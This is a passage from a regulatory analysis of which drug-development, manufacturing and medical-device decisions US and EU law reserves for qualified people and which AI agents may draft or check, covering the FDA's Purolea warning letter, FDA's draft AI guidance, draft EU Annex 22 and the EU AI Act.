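US rules give sponsors wide freedom in designing a trial and don't specify who within a company must choose the dose, the measure of success or the sites. 21 CFR 312.53 requires the sponsor to select only investigators with suitable training and experience. An agent could make that selection, and the sponsor would be at fault if an investigator turned out to be unqualified. But before an investigator takes part, the sponsor must obtain a signed statement in which the investigator promises to conduct or supervise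 the trial personally.

ICH E6(R3), the international guideline on good clinical practice, says sponsors should use qualified people, such as statisticians and physicians, throughout a trial. The guideline isn't binding in the US, but it makes it harder to defend a trial design that no expert has examined. A sponsor can transfer some of its duties to a contract research organization in writing, but the rules have no equivalent provision for software.

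The law is much stricter about ethical approval. Under 21 CFR Part 56, a US institutional review board needs at least five members with varied backgrounds, including someone whose main concerns aren't scientific and someone with no other tie to the institution. A majority of the members present at a meeting must approve the trial, although the chair or an experienced member can approve some minimal-risk research and minor changes alone. The board can invite outside experts to help, but they may not vote, and presumably an agent may not either. An agent may still summarise the protocol or point out that the consent form leaves out a known side effect. In the EU, Regulation 536/2014 requires several qualified people without conflicts of interest to assess a drug trial, and at least one layperson must take part.

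During a trial, medical decisions belong to the investigator and other qualified clinicians. US rules define a drug investigator as an individual under whose immediate direction participants receive the drug (21 CFR 312.3) and define device investigators in nearly the same way (21 CFR 812.3). In EU drug trials, the investigator must be a doctor or a member of another profession that national law accepts for the role. ICH E6(R3) generally gives a qualified physician or dentist overall responsibility for medical decisions in the trial.

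If an agent notices that a participant's liver enzymes have doubled, it may alert the doctor and suggest a lower dose, but the doctor must decide. If the protocol already tells staff to halve the dose at a certain enzyme level, people have made the decision in advance, and an agent that applies the rule is doing little more than arithmetic. But judging whether the rise came from a hepatitis infection instead of the drug is still a medical decision.

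EU law also reserves part of the consent process for people. A qualified member of the trial team must interview each prospective participant, and both must sign the consent form. An agent could answer a participant's questions at any hour, but it couldn't replace the interview.

### Drug manufacturing

eCFR's *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals* (1978), the US government's online copy of 21 CFR Part 211, requires a drug manufacturer's quality unit to approve or reject ingredients, containers, labels and finished products. The unit must also approve or reject every procedure or specification that affects the drug's identity, strength, quality or purity, and must review and approve all production records before the manufacturer releases a batch.

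FDA exempts most drugs made for Phase 1 trials from Part 211 until they enter Phase 2, though the general legal duty of good manufacturing practice still applies to them. An agent that drafts specifications for a Phase 1 trial therefore works under looser rules than one that drafts them for a later phase.

Designating an AI agent as the quality unit would be hard to defend under Part 211, although the regulation does not explicitly require the unit to consist of people. A related definition in 21 CFR 210.3 allows the unit to be "any person or organizational element" that the firm designates. But under Part 211, people who make drugs must have the education, training and experience for their jobs, and the company must have enough qualified personnel to supervise the work. One person must also prepare and sign the master production record, which is in effect the recipe for every batch, and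 a second person must independently check and sign it.

Part 211 also specifies where machines can take the place of people. Normally, a second person must check each weighed ingredient. If automated equipment does the weighing, only one person is needed, to check the result. The eCFR lists similar exceptions for adding ingredients, calculating a batch's yield and cleaning equipment. FDA wrote no such exception for the master production record or the quality unit's approvals, so the natural reading is that people must make those decisions.

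EU law is more explicit. Directive 2001/83/EC requires every drug manufacturer to have at least one Qualified Person, who normally needs a university degree in a field such as pharmacy, chemistry or medicine, plus practical experience. This person must certify in a register that each batch complies with the law and the drug's marketing authorisation. National authorities can suspend a Qualified Person who faces disciplinary proceedings, a measure that would make little sense for software. Drugs for EU clinical trials also need a Qualified Person's certification.

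The EU's GMP guide lets the Qualified Person rely on checks by trained staff and on the company's quality system instead of repeating every test. An agent could therefore compare a batch record with the specification and list the deviations. The Qualified Person would still have to certify the batch and would be personally answerable for doing so. A US quality unit doesn't necessarily have a single member who is answerable in this way.

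### What an electronic signature attests

Many of these rules require a signature, and companies often sign electronically. 21 CFR Part 11 sets the US conditions for doing so. eCFR's *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997) defines an electronic signature as symbols "executed, adopted, or authorized by an individual" to be as legally binding as their handwritten signature. A signed record must show the signer's name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship.

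The signature thus shows who took a position on the record, what that position was, and when they took it, but not whether the record is correct or the signer read it carefully.

The text of Part 11 supports the view that an agent can't give such a signature. Before a company assigns an individual an electronic signature, it must verify their identity. The signature must be unique to that individual, and the company must have written policies that hold individuals accountable for actions taken under their signatures. An agent isn't an individual, and it has no handwritten signature for an electronic one to match.

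The words "authorized by an individual" do not let a manager have an agent sign for her with her password. Part 11 allows only the genuine owner to use a signature made with a password, and the system must make misuse impossible unless at least two people work together. If an agent logged in with the manager's password and clicked "approve", the signature would break these rules even if she had asked the agent to do it.

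Rules other than Part 11, such as the one on master production records, determine which records need a signature. An agent can therefore prepare records and send them to the right people if the system logs what changed and when. This is somewhat uncertain, because the eCFR text of Part 11 limits access to "authorized individuals", a phrase that doesn't fit an agent well. FDA is unlikely to read this as a ban on automated data entry, which was common in regulated companies long before AI agents. Still, an agent should have its own account, so that the log shows whether the agent or a person made each change.

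EU law also reserves electronic signatures for people, and does so more directly. Regulation 910/2014, on electronic identification, defines a signatory as a natural person. A company can apply an electronic seal to show where a document came from, but the regulation treats seals and signatures separately.

### The Purolea letter

On 2 April 2026, FDA applied the rules on the quality unit to a company that had used AI agents, in a warning letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab. The company, in Livonia, Michigan, made homeopathic drugs, including products sold for shingles and genital herpes. FDA had inspected its factory over three days in October 2025.

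According to FDA's letter *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the company told investigators that it used AI agents to help it comply with FDA regulations. The agents wrote drug specifications, procedures, and master production or control records. These documents define the product and how workers must make it, so an error could affect every batch. The letter doesn't describe the agents in detail, so they may have been ordinary chatbots that only produced text.

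FDA objected to the company's failure to review the documents for accuracy and compliance, not to the drafting itself. It called this failure a violation of 21 CFR 211.22(c), which makes the quality unit responsible for approving procedures and specifications.

The investigators also found that Purolea had sold its products without process validation, which means gathering evidence that a manufacturing process reliably produces a drug of the right quality. FDA cited 21 CFR 211.100, which requires written procedures for production and process control. According to FDA, the company replied that it hadn't known about the requirement because its AI agent had "never told" it. FDA presented this as an example of overreliance on AI.

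Purolea had already stopped making drugs, but if it resumes and uses AI for manufacturing compliance, FDA wants every output or recommendation from an agent to be "reviewed and cleared by an authorized human representative" of the quality unit. In its letter, FDA bases this on 21 CFR 211.22 and 211.100 and on section 501(a)(2)(B) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, under which a drug is adulterated if its manufacture doesn't follow good manufacturing practice.

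Neither of those regulations contains the word "human". eCFR's *Responsibilities of quality control unit* shows that 211.22 still didn't contain it in August 2026. The letter therefore gives FDA's interpretation of the existing rules, an interpretation that fits how Part 211 treats automated equipment.

Under FDA's wording, an agent may inform or recommend, because a person can clear its output before anyone uses it. A workflow in which a new specification takes effect unless someone objects wouldn't meet FDA's demand, because if everyone stays silent, nobody has cleared it.

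Reviewing the documents might not have been enough, however, because process validation was missing, and a reviewer could have checked every page the agents wrote and found nothing wrong. Hubmayr, in *What You're Not Told by AI*, a post on the blog of the pharmaceutical engineering society ISPE, warns that a clean, professional procedure can leave out something this basic without any sign that it is missing. The reviewer has to know what the law requires before reading the agent's work. In *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026), the lawyer Kalie Richardson similarly thinks nobody at Purolea knew enough to recognise that the AI was wrong, in which case a human signature from the company would have added very little.

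### How far the letter reaches

Purolea is an extreme case, and FDA would very probably have sent it a warning letter even if it had never used AI. The agency found insects, filth and leaves in the factory. The company hadn't tested finished products for harmful microbes or properly tested its ingredients, including some at risk of a type of contamination that has killed people elsewhere. Its quality unit hadn't made sure anyone reviewed batch records before products went out, and FDA considered its shingles and herpes products unapproved new drugs.

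The letter therefore gives little indication of how FDA would treat a large company whose qualified staff review an agent's drafts too quickly. It also doesn't bind any other company, though the regulations it cites do bind other drug manufacturers. A warning letter gives FDA's view of one firm's violations, and in *Holistic Candlers v. FDA* (2012), a US appeals court held that the warning letters before it weren't final agency action.

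Lawyers have mostly read the warning letter this narrowly. James Boiani, quoted in BioSpace's *FDA’s first AI-focused cGMP warning letter signals new scrutiny for manufacturers*, calls it a traditional enforcement action in which AI was heavily involved. He thinks the cause was unusual, because the company had replaced people with software. Richardson also doesn't think FDA objects to AI drafting.

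Earlier warning letters about AI mostly concerned whether an AI product was itself a medical device that needed FDA oversight, according to Morgan Lewis' *FDA's Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance*. NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* counts Purolea's as the fourth warning letter to mention AI. Global Key Solutions' *The Prevalence of AI in FDA Correspondence* (2026) reviews five documents from a search that also covered inspection reports. In all five, the remarks about AI accompany more serious and better-established violations. These documents are too few to show much of a trend, but so far FDA doesn't seem to be looking for AI use as an offence in itself.

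No later FDA letter about a company's reliance on AI agents appears to be public as of early October 2026. A letter of 18 September 2026 to a compounding pharmacy concerns a related problem, though not AI. Compounding pharmacies prepare medicines for individual patients, and the law allows them to make a near-copy of an approved drug only if the prescriber determines that the change makes a significant difference for that patient. Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) reports that some prescriptions contained identical wording, which suggested to FDA that prescribers had chosen it from a menu. FDA said such practices call the prescriber's individual judgement into question. The case concerns a different law, but a quality manager who approves agent-written justifications with one click could face a similar objection.

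### Device design and risk

Part 211 doesn't apply to device makers, and device law names fewer decision-makers. Nichols (2026), in *What the Purolea Warning Letter Really Means for AI in Medtech*, still advises device companies to pay attention to the letter. He reads it as describing a company that had no functioning quality unit and tried to use AI in its place. Nichols works for Greenlight Guru, which sells quality software to device makers, but his reading fits FDA's findings.

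The main US device rule, 21 CFR Part 820, changed on 2 February 2026. The new Quality Management System Regulation replaced most of FDA's own text with ISO 13485, an international standard that device makers elsewhere already used. ISO 13485 requires design reviews at suitable stages by representatives of the functions involved in that stage and other specialists. The company must record who took part and when.

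The old US rule required each design review to include at least one person without direct responsibility for the stage under review. ISO 13485 has no such requirement, so the explicit US rule on an independent reviewer is gone. The standard does require top management to ensure that people have the independence they need to do work affecting quality, and a company may choose to keep an independent reviewer. A team that designs with an agent has good reason to keep one, since engineers who have worked with the agent for months may have adopted its assumptions.

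The rules on approval also became less specific. The old rule required a designated individual to approve design inputs, such as the infusion pump's eight-hour battery requirement, with a date and signature. ISO 13485 requires the company to review and approve them but doesn't specify who must do it. A company could argue that an agent may approve a routine input, but this argument would be weak for an input that matters to safety, because the standard also expects competent personnel to do work that affects quality. The standard is clearer about releasing a finished device, because it requires the company to record the identity of the person who authorised the release.

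Some risk remains after engineers have made a device as safe as they reasonably can. The pump's battery might still fail once in many thousands of nights. ISO 14971, the international standard for device risk management, requires the manufacturer to decide whether this residual risk is acceptable. Top management must set the policy for what counts as acceptable, and the people who carry out risk management must be competent. Before the device goes on sale, people with appropriate authority must review whether the company has followed its risk management plan and whether the overall residual risk is acceptable.

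ISO 14971 doesn't require a particular profession or a signature. It is a voluntary standard, although regulators in the US and Europe recognise it. An agent may estimate how often a pump's battery will fail and compare the estimate with the company's limit. If the estimate is above the limit and the company wants to argue that the pump's benefits justify the risk, people with authority should make that judgement.

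Article 15 of the EU Medical Device Regulation requires a manufacturer to have at least one person responsible for regulatory compliance. This person needs four years' experience in device regulation or quality management, or one year with a relevant degree or equivalent qualification. Small companies may use someone from outside if that person is permanently and continuously available to them.

The compliance person must ensure that someone properly checks devices before release, that the technical documents stay up to date and that the company meets its duties to monitor and report problems after sale. Article 15 doesn't require the compliance person to do all the work personally. An agent could compare test results with the technical file every night. But if it missed a failed battery test, the company would still need a qualified person who had made sure the checking system worked.

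Device submissions also need people. An agent may choose the existing device for a 510(k) comparison and draft the whole application, because no rule reserves that choice for a person. But the submission must include a statement that the submitter believes, to the best of "his or her knowledge", that the data are truthful and that no material fact is missing (21 CFR 807.87). In the EU, a person must sign the declaration that a device conforms to the law, which must include their name and function.

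### Decisions and their legal holders

Regulators have also written guidance for AI, which adds conditions to some of the uses in the last column.

| Decision | Who must make it | Legal source | What an agent may still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug target, molecule and lead | Nobody in particular | No reserved role; 21 CFR 58.3 leaves exploratory studies outside GLP | Decide and act, within animal-research and other general laws |
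| Conduct and interpretation of a GLP safety study | Study director: a qualified individual, who signs | 21 CFR 58.33, 58.120 and 58.185 | Analyse data and draft the report |
| Trial design and choice of sites | Sponsor, which may be a company | 21 CFR 312.50 and 312.53 | Propose or choose, with the sponsor responsible for the result |
| Ethical approval of a trial | Committee members, including a nonscientist or layperson | 21 CFR Part 56; Regulation 536/2014 | Summarise the protocol and point out gaps, without a vote |
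| Medical decisions about participants | Investigator or another qualified clinician | 21 CFR 312.60 and 812.100; Regulation 536/2014; ICH E6(R3) (guidance) | Monitor results, alert and recommend |
| Consent to an EU drug trial | The participant, after an interview with a qualified team member; both sign | Regulation 536/2014, Article 29 | Explain the trial and answer questions |
| US drug procedures, specifications and batch release | Quality unit; FDA expects a human to clear AI output | 21 CFR 211.22, 211.100 and 211.192 | Draft documents and compare records |
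| US master production record | Two people, who both sign | 21 CFR 211.186 | Prepare a draft |
| EU batch certification | Qualified Person: an individual with set qualifications | Directive 2001/83/EC, Articles 48 to 51 | Check the batch record and list deviations |
| Device design review | Representatives of the functions concerned and specialists; no independent reviewer required | ISO 13485, through 21 CFR Part 820 in the US | Prepare the review and look for conflicts in the design |
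| Device design approval | The manufacturer; the text names no particular approver | ISO 13485, through 21 CFR Part 820 in the US | Draft, check and recommend; approval by an agent alone would be hard to defend |
| Acceptance of a device's residual risk | The manufacturer, with a review by people who have authority | ISO 14971 (voluntary standard) | Estimate risks and compare them with set limits |
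| Oversight of EU device compliance | Person responsible for regulatory compliance, with set expertise | Medical Device Regulation, Article 15 | Check documents and test results |
| Electronic signature on a US regulated record | The individual who owns the signature | 21 CFR 11.100 and 11.200 | Prepare the record and send it to the signer |

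## What do regulators require before AI output may support a decision?

Regulators in the US and EU expect a company to define what its AI is for, assess the harm a wrong answer could do, and collect more evidence when that harm is greater. As of November 2026, most of the guidance on this for drug development consists of drafts or non-binding principles. A company can ignore a draft without breaking the law, but it must still follow the binding rules on study directors, quality units and signatures, and an inspector may ask why it trusted the software. The strictest new text, a draft EU guideline on drug manufacturing, would bar large language models, and therefore most AI agents, from uses that directly affect the quality of a medicine.

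### FDA's seven steps

The main US text is FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (January 2025). It covers AI that produces information for decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Those decisions include FDA's own and the ones companies make to comply with its rules, such as whether to release a batch.

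The company first writes down the question that the AI will help answer (step 1). It then defines the AI's role in answering that question, called the context of use, and states what other evidence will count toward the answer (step 2). Next, it rates the model risk, meaning the possibility that the AI's output leads to a wrong decision and so to harm (step 3). It plans how to show that the output is credible enough for that level of risk (step 4), carries out the plan (step 5) and reports the results, including any departures from the plan (step 6). Finally, the company or FDA decides whether the AI is good enough for that use (step 7).

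Model risk depends on two ratings, which the company makes separately. Model influence is how much the AI's output counts relative to the other evidence. Decision consequence is how bad a wrong decision would be, and FDA recommends considering both the severity and the probability of the harm. Model risk rises with either rating. There is no formula, so two competent teams could reach different ratings, which is one reason FDA encourages companies to discuss theirs with the agency early.

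In one of FDA's two examples, an AI system inspects images of every vial of an injectable drug to check the volume. A wrongly filled vial could lead to a medication error, so the decision consequence is high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample of vials from each batch before release. The AI's influence is therefore low, and FDA rates the model risk as medium.

### The method applied to one trial

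In FDA's other example, Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The sponsor now wants to use an AI model to predict each participant's risk from baseline characteristics and laboratory values, and to send those at low risk home.

In the proposed context of use, the model's output alone determines which participants don't need to stay, so the model influence is high. The decision consequence is also high, because a participant sent home by mistake could have the reaction far from proper treatment. The model risk is therefore high.

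FDA's example ends there, but invented numbers can illustrate the later steps. For a high-risk model, FDA may ask for a full description of the model, its training data and its tests. The test data should be independent of the training data, for instance from a different trial, and every performance estimate should have a confidence interval. Suppose the sponsor tests the model on a trial in which 20 of 400 participants had the reaction, and the model puts 19 of those 20 in the high-risk group. The model has identified 95% of the participants who had the reaction, but with only 20 cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 75% to nearly 100%. It might therefore miss as many as one in four of the people who will have the reaction, and they would be sent home.

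At step 7, the sponsor would probably have to conclude that the model can't decide alone. It could collect more data, change the model, add safeguards or give up the idea. It could also add other evidence, such as a blood test four hours after the dose that everyone must pass before going home. The consequence of a mistake would stay high, but the model's influence would fall, so the risk might drop to medium, as it did for the vials.

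Adding a doctor's signature might achieve much less, because a doctor who saw only the data the model had already used, and nearly always agreed with it, would add almost no new evidence. Where a person takes part, the draft recommends evaluating "the performance of the human-AI team", not just the model, so the sponsor would have to find out how many of the model's mistakes the doctor caught.

### Where the draft stops

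The draft doesn't cover drug discovery. It also leaves out AI that makes operations more efficient, for example by allocating resources or drafting a submission, as long as the AI doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results.

That condition brings some agents that seem clerical back within scope. An agent that only improves the wording of a clinical study report is outside the draft's scope, but McKinsey's report-writing system also runs analyses, so it would be hard to argue that the draft doesn't apply to it.

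A toxicity prediction that chemists use to rank molecules in discovery becomes evidence once the sponsor includes it in an application to start human trials. This may happen more often if FDA's September 2026 rule, which admits computer models as safety evidence, takes effect in February 2027 as planned. National Law Review's *Beyond Animal Testing* notes that FDA's related draft guidance on alternatives to animal tests also begins with the specific decision a method is meant to support. FDA's acceptance of a method in one application therefore isn't general approval of it.

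FDA hasn't finalised the January 2025 draft, as far as public records show up to November 2026. FDA still listed it as "not for implementation" in June 2026, and Henderson, in *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development*, describes it as pending more than a year after the comment period closed. Henderson nevertheless advises companies to write a context-of-use statement for any model whose output might go into a submission. This seems sensible, since a company that writes the statement after testing may find that it tested the model for the wrong use.

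FDA's drug centre plans more guidance on AI. Its list of plans for the year, *CDER Guidance Agenda* (2026), includes a draft on AI quality in manufacturing. *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the centre later added one on checking AI-based software in manufacturing and clinical investigations. The centre doesn't have to issue either. ICH M15, an international guideline on the use of quantitative models in drug development, became final in January 2026 and expressly covers AI models, according to Crowell & Moring's *Artificial Intelligence In Life Sciences* (2026). New US documents may use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because an executive order now has federal agencies make that change (FDA, 2026).

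FDA has been stricter about AI agents in manufacturing than its risk-based draft suggests. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) quotes Michael Davis, then acting head of FDA's drug centre, as saying that an "expert human representative" of the quality unit must clear any output from an AI agent before anyone acts on it. This repeats the demand in the Purolea letter and adds the word "expert".

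Davis's position is hard to reconcile with the vial example, in which nobody approves the AI's verdict on each vial. FDA may see a difference between a tested model that makes one kind of measurement and an agent that writes procedures, but it hasn't explained how to distinguish them or said whether a more reliable agent would need less review. Until it does, quality staff who might be held responsible for a violation have little reason to review less.

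### What FDA and EMA agree on

In January 2026, FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) published ten joint principles for AI that generates or analyses evidence about drugs. The principles aren't binding, and EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) describes each in only a sentence or two.

The fourth principle is that AI should have a well-defined context of use. "Help the drug safety team" would be too vague for an agent. "Compare each new side-effect report with earlier ones and flag possible duplicates for a safety officer" would be much better because it names the task and the person who acts on the answer, and a company can test it.

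The principles refer to human oversight in several places, but none requires a person to approve every output. The first says that AI should be "human-centric by design", which is too general to settle a practical dispute. The second calls for validation and oversight in proportion to the context of use and the risk, so it allows lighter oversight of low-risk work. The eighth is more demanding because it calls for tests of the complete system, "including human-AI interactions". If a company tests an agent with two experienced reviewers and then gives it to one reviewer with 300 cases a day, the test results no longer apply to the system in use.

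The sixth principle may be the hardest for agents to meet. It calls for traceable and verifiable records of data sources, processing steps and "analytical decisions". A conventional analysis might contain ten such decisions, all in a plan written by a statistician, while an agent may make dozens to produce one number and make different ones when it repeats the analysis.

Under the remaining principles, companies should follow existing standards, including GxP (3), involve experts in both the AI and its use (5), and build models soundly from suitable data (7). They should also monitor and re-evaluate the AI on a schedule (9) and explain its performance and limits to users and patients in plain language (10).

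EMA had already given more detailed advice in its *Reflection paper on the use of artificial intelligence in the medicinal product lifecycle* (2024). The paper puts responsibility on the company that applies for or holds the marketing authorisation, and calls for more caution where AI could harm patients or strongly affect a regulator's decision. Unlike FDA's draft, it covers drug discovery. EMA considers the risk there low because a poor model mostly hurts the company that uses it, but expects higher standards if the results become part of the evidence that regulators review.

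The paper calls for sponsors of pivotal trials to lock and document their models before anyone opens the data that will test the trial's hypothesis. Otherwise, an agent could choose its analysis after seeing which patients did well and find a favorable result by chance. A sponsor could still have an agent write the analysis code if people check and freeze it before opening the data. The paper also calls for close human supervision of generative AI that drafts product information, because such models can produce plausible but wrong text.

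### The draft EU rule for manufacturing

Annex 22 would add a chapter on AI to the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice. The European Commission opened a public consultation in July 2025 on the draft annex and on revised texts covering documentation and computerised systems (*Stakeholders' Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*). The draft applies to AI models in "critical applications", which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, according to the copy from PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates.

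In those applications, the draft allows only static, deterministic models. QbD Group, a consultancy, explains that a static model doesn't adapt to new data during use, and a deterministic model gives identical outputs for identical inputs. According to the text ISPE quotes, models with a probabilistic output "should not be used in critical GMP applications". A language model normally picks each word partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Even with the randomness turned off, a manufacturer couldn't use a language model there, because the draft also excludes generative AI and large language models by name.

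A model that qualifies must still be shown in testing to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. For example, if human inspectors catch 97% of cracked tablets, a model that catches 95% fails. The company therefore can't set the target until it has measured how well its inspectors perform. It must also keep the test data separate from the training data. During testing, the system should record which features of the test data led to each result. The company should consider having the model mark a result as undecided when its confidence is very low.

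Under the draft, a company may use generative models in non-critical applications if staff with suitable qualifications and training are always responsible for making sure the output suits its purpose. In critical applications, a company may do less testing of a permitted model if a person makes the final decision. The company must then monitor that person's performance as it would for any manual task, and may have to require them to check every output.

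The boundary between critical and non-critical uses isn't always clear. Using a language model to write a quiz for new staff is non-critical and using one to decide whether to reject a batch is critical, but using one to draft a cleaning procedure is harder to classify. The procedure affects product quality, but a manufacturer could argue that the draft has no direct effect because a person must approve it first. If inspectors accepted this argument, the ban's effectiveness would depend heavily on how well that person reviewed the draft.

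### Ban or risk-based rule?

At a meeting in February 2026, industry associations asked EMA to relax the ban and take a more flexible approach that could allow generative AI even in critical applications, within a robust risk-based framework (EMA, 2026). Regulators took no position on the request. By then the consultation had drawn about 1,300 comments.

The inspectors' reasons are clearest in their questions to experts in EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, the page for a workshop on Annex 22. They ask whether guardrails (automatic controls around a model) can reliably stop invented data and incorrect recommendations. They also worry about uses where a fault is hard to detect but could seriously affect a patient. Repeatability also matters for inspections. If a deterministic model classifies 990 of 1,000 test images correctly, an inspector can rerun the test and confirm that it classifies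 the same 990 correctly. A probabilistic model might score 990 again but get different images wrong.

But a deterministic model can make the same mistake every time, and its test score only estimates how it will handle new images. Human inspectors don't give identical answers either, and manufacturers have long relied on them. The case for a risk-based rule is therefore quite strong where a separate check is easy. For example, a language model could copy figures from a scanned batch record, and ordinary software could compare them with the readings stored by the equipment. The case is much weaker for a judgement such as whether a brief temperature rise damaged a vaccine, where a wrong explanation may sound as convincing as a right one.

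EMA held the workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026, with an open session on the first day and a closed meeting of the drafting group on the second. Its questions included whether there are critical decisions for which "no combination of guardrails and oversight would be sufficient". EMA invited academics as well as industry experts, but *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists a speaker from an industry or professional association for all six topics. The drafting group may therefore have heard the case for relaxing the ban more fully than the case for keeping it.

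EMA said it expected a report from the workshop, but none appears to be public as of November 2026. Scilife, which sells quality software, points out that the workshop didn't amend the draft. In February EMA expected to publish the final annex by the end of 2026, but by June it expected early 2027, according to its *Final Minutes* (2026). A manufacturer that buys an agent for critical work now is relying on a change that EMA has only said it is considering.

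The June minutes also list EU guidance on AI in clinical development and in drug safety monitoring, with a public consultation on the drug safety guidance planned for 2027. In early results from a survey on that guidance, regulators and companies picked human oversight as the most critical topic.

### When the EU AI Act applies

The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) is binding law, but it doesn't apply to much of this work. It exempts AI systems built and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Because the exemption depends on what the system is for, it would normally cover an agent that a company builds only to design molecules, but not a general-purpose assistant that the company also uses for contracts and marketing, even while a chemist is using it.

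A system that loses the exemption is high-risk, and so carries the act's heaviest duties, only if it serves one of a list of sensitive purposes or is part of a regulated product that needs an outside assessment. Ranking molecules, drafting trial protocols and comparing batch records aren't on the list. But an agent that coordinates a trial could become high-risk if it also monitored individual staff performance, because the list includes managing employees.

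Most AI-enabled medical devices that need a notified body's certificate are high-risk. An agent that recommends a dose for a particular trial participant may be high-risk too, because it may count as a medical device, and software that informs treatment decisions usually needs a certificate. An agent that analyses pooled results for the sponsor isn't used to treat anyone. The act also exempts testing before a system goes on the market, except tests in real-world conditions. A developer that tries out a diagnostic system on hospital patients therefore can't assume that calling the project research keeps it outside the act.

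Providers of high-risk systems must ensure that their systems log events automatically and that people can understand, override and stop them. The act specifically requires providers to make overseers aware of automation bias. These duties were due to start in August 2026 for the listed purposes and August 2027 for regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. At EMA's June meeting, Commission staff agreed to work out what the omnibus means for medicines regulation.

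### Approving changes in advance

FDA's January 2025 draft guidance covers drugs, although it takes its main ideas from a standard for computer models of medical devices. ISO 13485 instead requires a device maker that uses an agent in its quality system to validate the software in proportion to the risk. For AI inside a device, US law has a mechanism that looks more like delegation.

A heart monitor manufacturer may expect to retrain the algorithm that detects irregular rhythms as it collects more recordings. A significant change to the algorithm would normally need a new submission to FDA. Under a 2022 law, the manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its original submission. If FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new submission for each one.

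The plan must describe the modifications, set out a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their impact, according to R&D World's *Bridging the gap between AI innovation and compliance*. The heart monitor's plan might allow retraining on recordings from a new sensor if the algorithm still detects at least 95% of irregular rhythms in a fixed test. If a new version detects only 93%, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. FDA also planned final guidance on such plans for medical devices in general, according to its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*.

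Henderson warns drug companies that they have no formally named equivalent. But FDA's draft offers something close for AI in drug manufacturing. Under an existing guideline, ICH Q12, a company can propose which features of a model matter for approval and agree with FDA in advance on which changes it can make without first filing a submission.

People could delegate to agents in much the same way, by approving limits once and letting the agent act within them. This works best for narrow, repeated decisions. A study team might let an agent replace hospitals that recruit poorly, but only with hospitals from a list of 60 that the team has already checked, and no more than three times a month. The team knows every possible choice beforehand, and ordinary software can block a fourth replacement in a month. A broader instruction, such as "find suitable hospitals", sets no limit that software could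 enforce.

Even in the narrow case, the agent would have more freedom than the device. The manufacturer tests each new version of the heart monitor's algorithm before patients depend on it, but nobody checks the agent's choice of hospital before the invitation goes out. FDA also reviews the device maker's limits, while a sponsor would usually approve its own and might set them too wide when a trial is running late. A change control plan is still a good model for writing down an agent's limits, but FDA's acceptance of such plans isn't evidence that it would accept an agent's unreviewed decisions.

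### FDA's own agents

FDA has given its own staff AI agents. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that in December 2025 the agency announced plans to use them in premarket reviews, inspections and administrative work, in addition to Elsa, a language model that helps staff write and summarise reports. Staff can choose whether to use the agents. The number of AI uses the agency reported rose 148% between 2024 and 2025.

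The commissioner who promoted these tools has since left, as have the chief AI officer and the acting chief information officer. Tala Fakhouri, listed in the January 2025 draft as a contact at FDA's drug centre, told Bilodeau it was now unclear who leads the agency's AI work. The acting commissioner says AI remains a top priority.

A company can't treat the FDA's own use of AI as permission to rely on it. When an agent summarises an application for an FDA reviewer, the application must still contain the same evidence. The company's agent and the reviewer's agent may also run on similar models and overlook the same mistake.

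### What the texts leave open for agents

Most of these texts assume a model that takes in data and returns an answer. An agent also decides where to get the data and what to do with the answer. In the Drug A trial, the sponsor might replace its single model with three agents: one to collect laboratory values from hospital records, one to estimate each participant's risk, and one to book a bed or arrange the journey home.

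FDA's draft would have the sponsor test the risk estimate thoroughly, but it doesn't address whether the first agent should be able to alter the records it reads, or whether the third may discharge someone without a nurse's approval. The draft leaves cybersecurity out of scope, though it advises companies to consider the subject. Existing rules on electronic records restrict who can open or change a file, but none of the new texts specifies which tools an agent may have access to, or which combinations are too dangerous.

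Hand-offs between agents also get little attention. Draft Annex 22 allows a model to consist of several models, each automating one step, and the eighth FDA–EMA principle calls for assessing the complete system. Neither specifies who should check what passes from one step to the next. If the collecting agent picks up a laboratory value from the wrong month, the second agent may calculate the risk correctly from that value. The participant would then go home by mistake, even though both agents could pass their own tests.

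After such a mistake, investigators would need to reconstruct what happened. The sixth principle supports keeping a record of each step, but leaves unclear whether the record should cover only the final code or also every tool call, the instructions and the exact version of the language model. This matters because a supplier may update or withdraw a hosted model, after which nobody can rerun the same steps. Crowell & Moring warn that results may fall short of FDA's expectations if a company can't reproduce them from the same data. An agent's own explanation can't replace the record, because a language model can give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its choice.

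In its draft, FDA asks companies that use a pre-trained model to specify the data it was trained on, but companies that rent a language model from another firm usually can't. EMA's workshop questions include how a manufacturer could audit guardrails that run outside its control. Researchers have begun to propose tests for agents' planning and tool use, as in the VITAL framework, but a company that adopts them today can't know whether an inspector will consider them enough.

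## How much autonomy should an agent have for a given task?

An AI agent should have no more autonomy in a task than the company can justify with evidence from that task, and less if a mistake would be hard to undo or could hurt a trial participant. Regulators haven't explained how to rate a particular agent on this basis, but several groups proposed methods in 2026.

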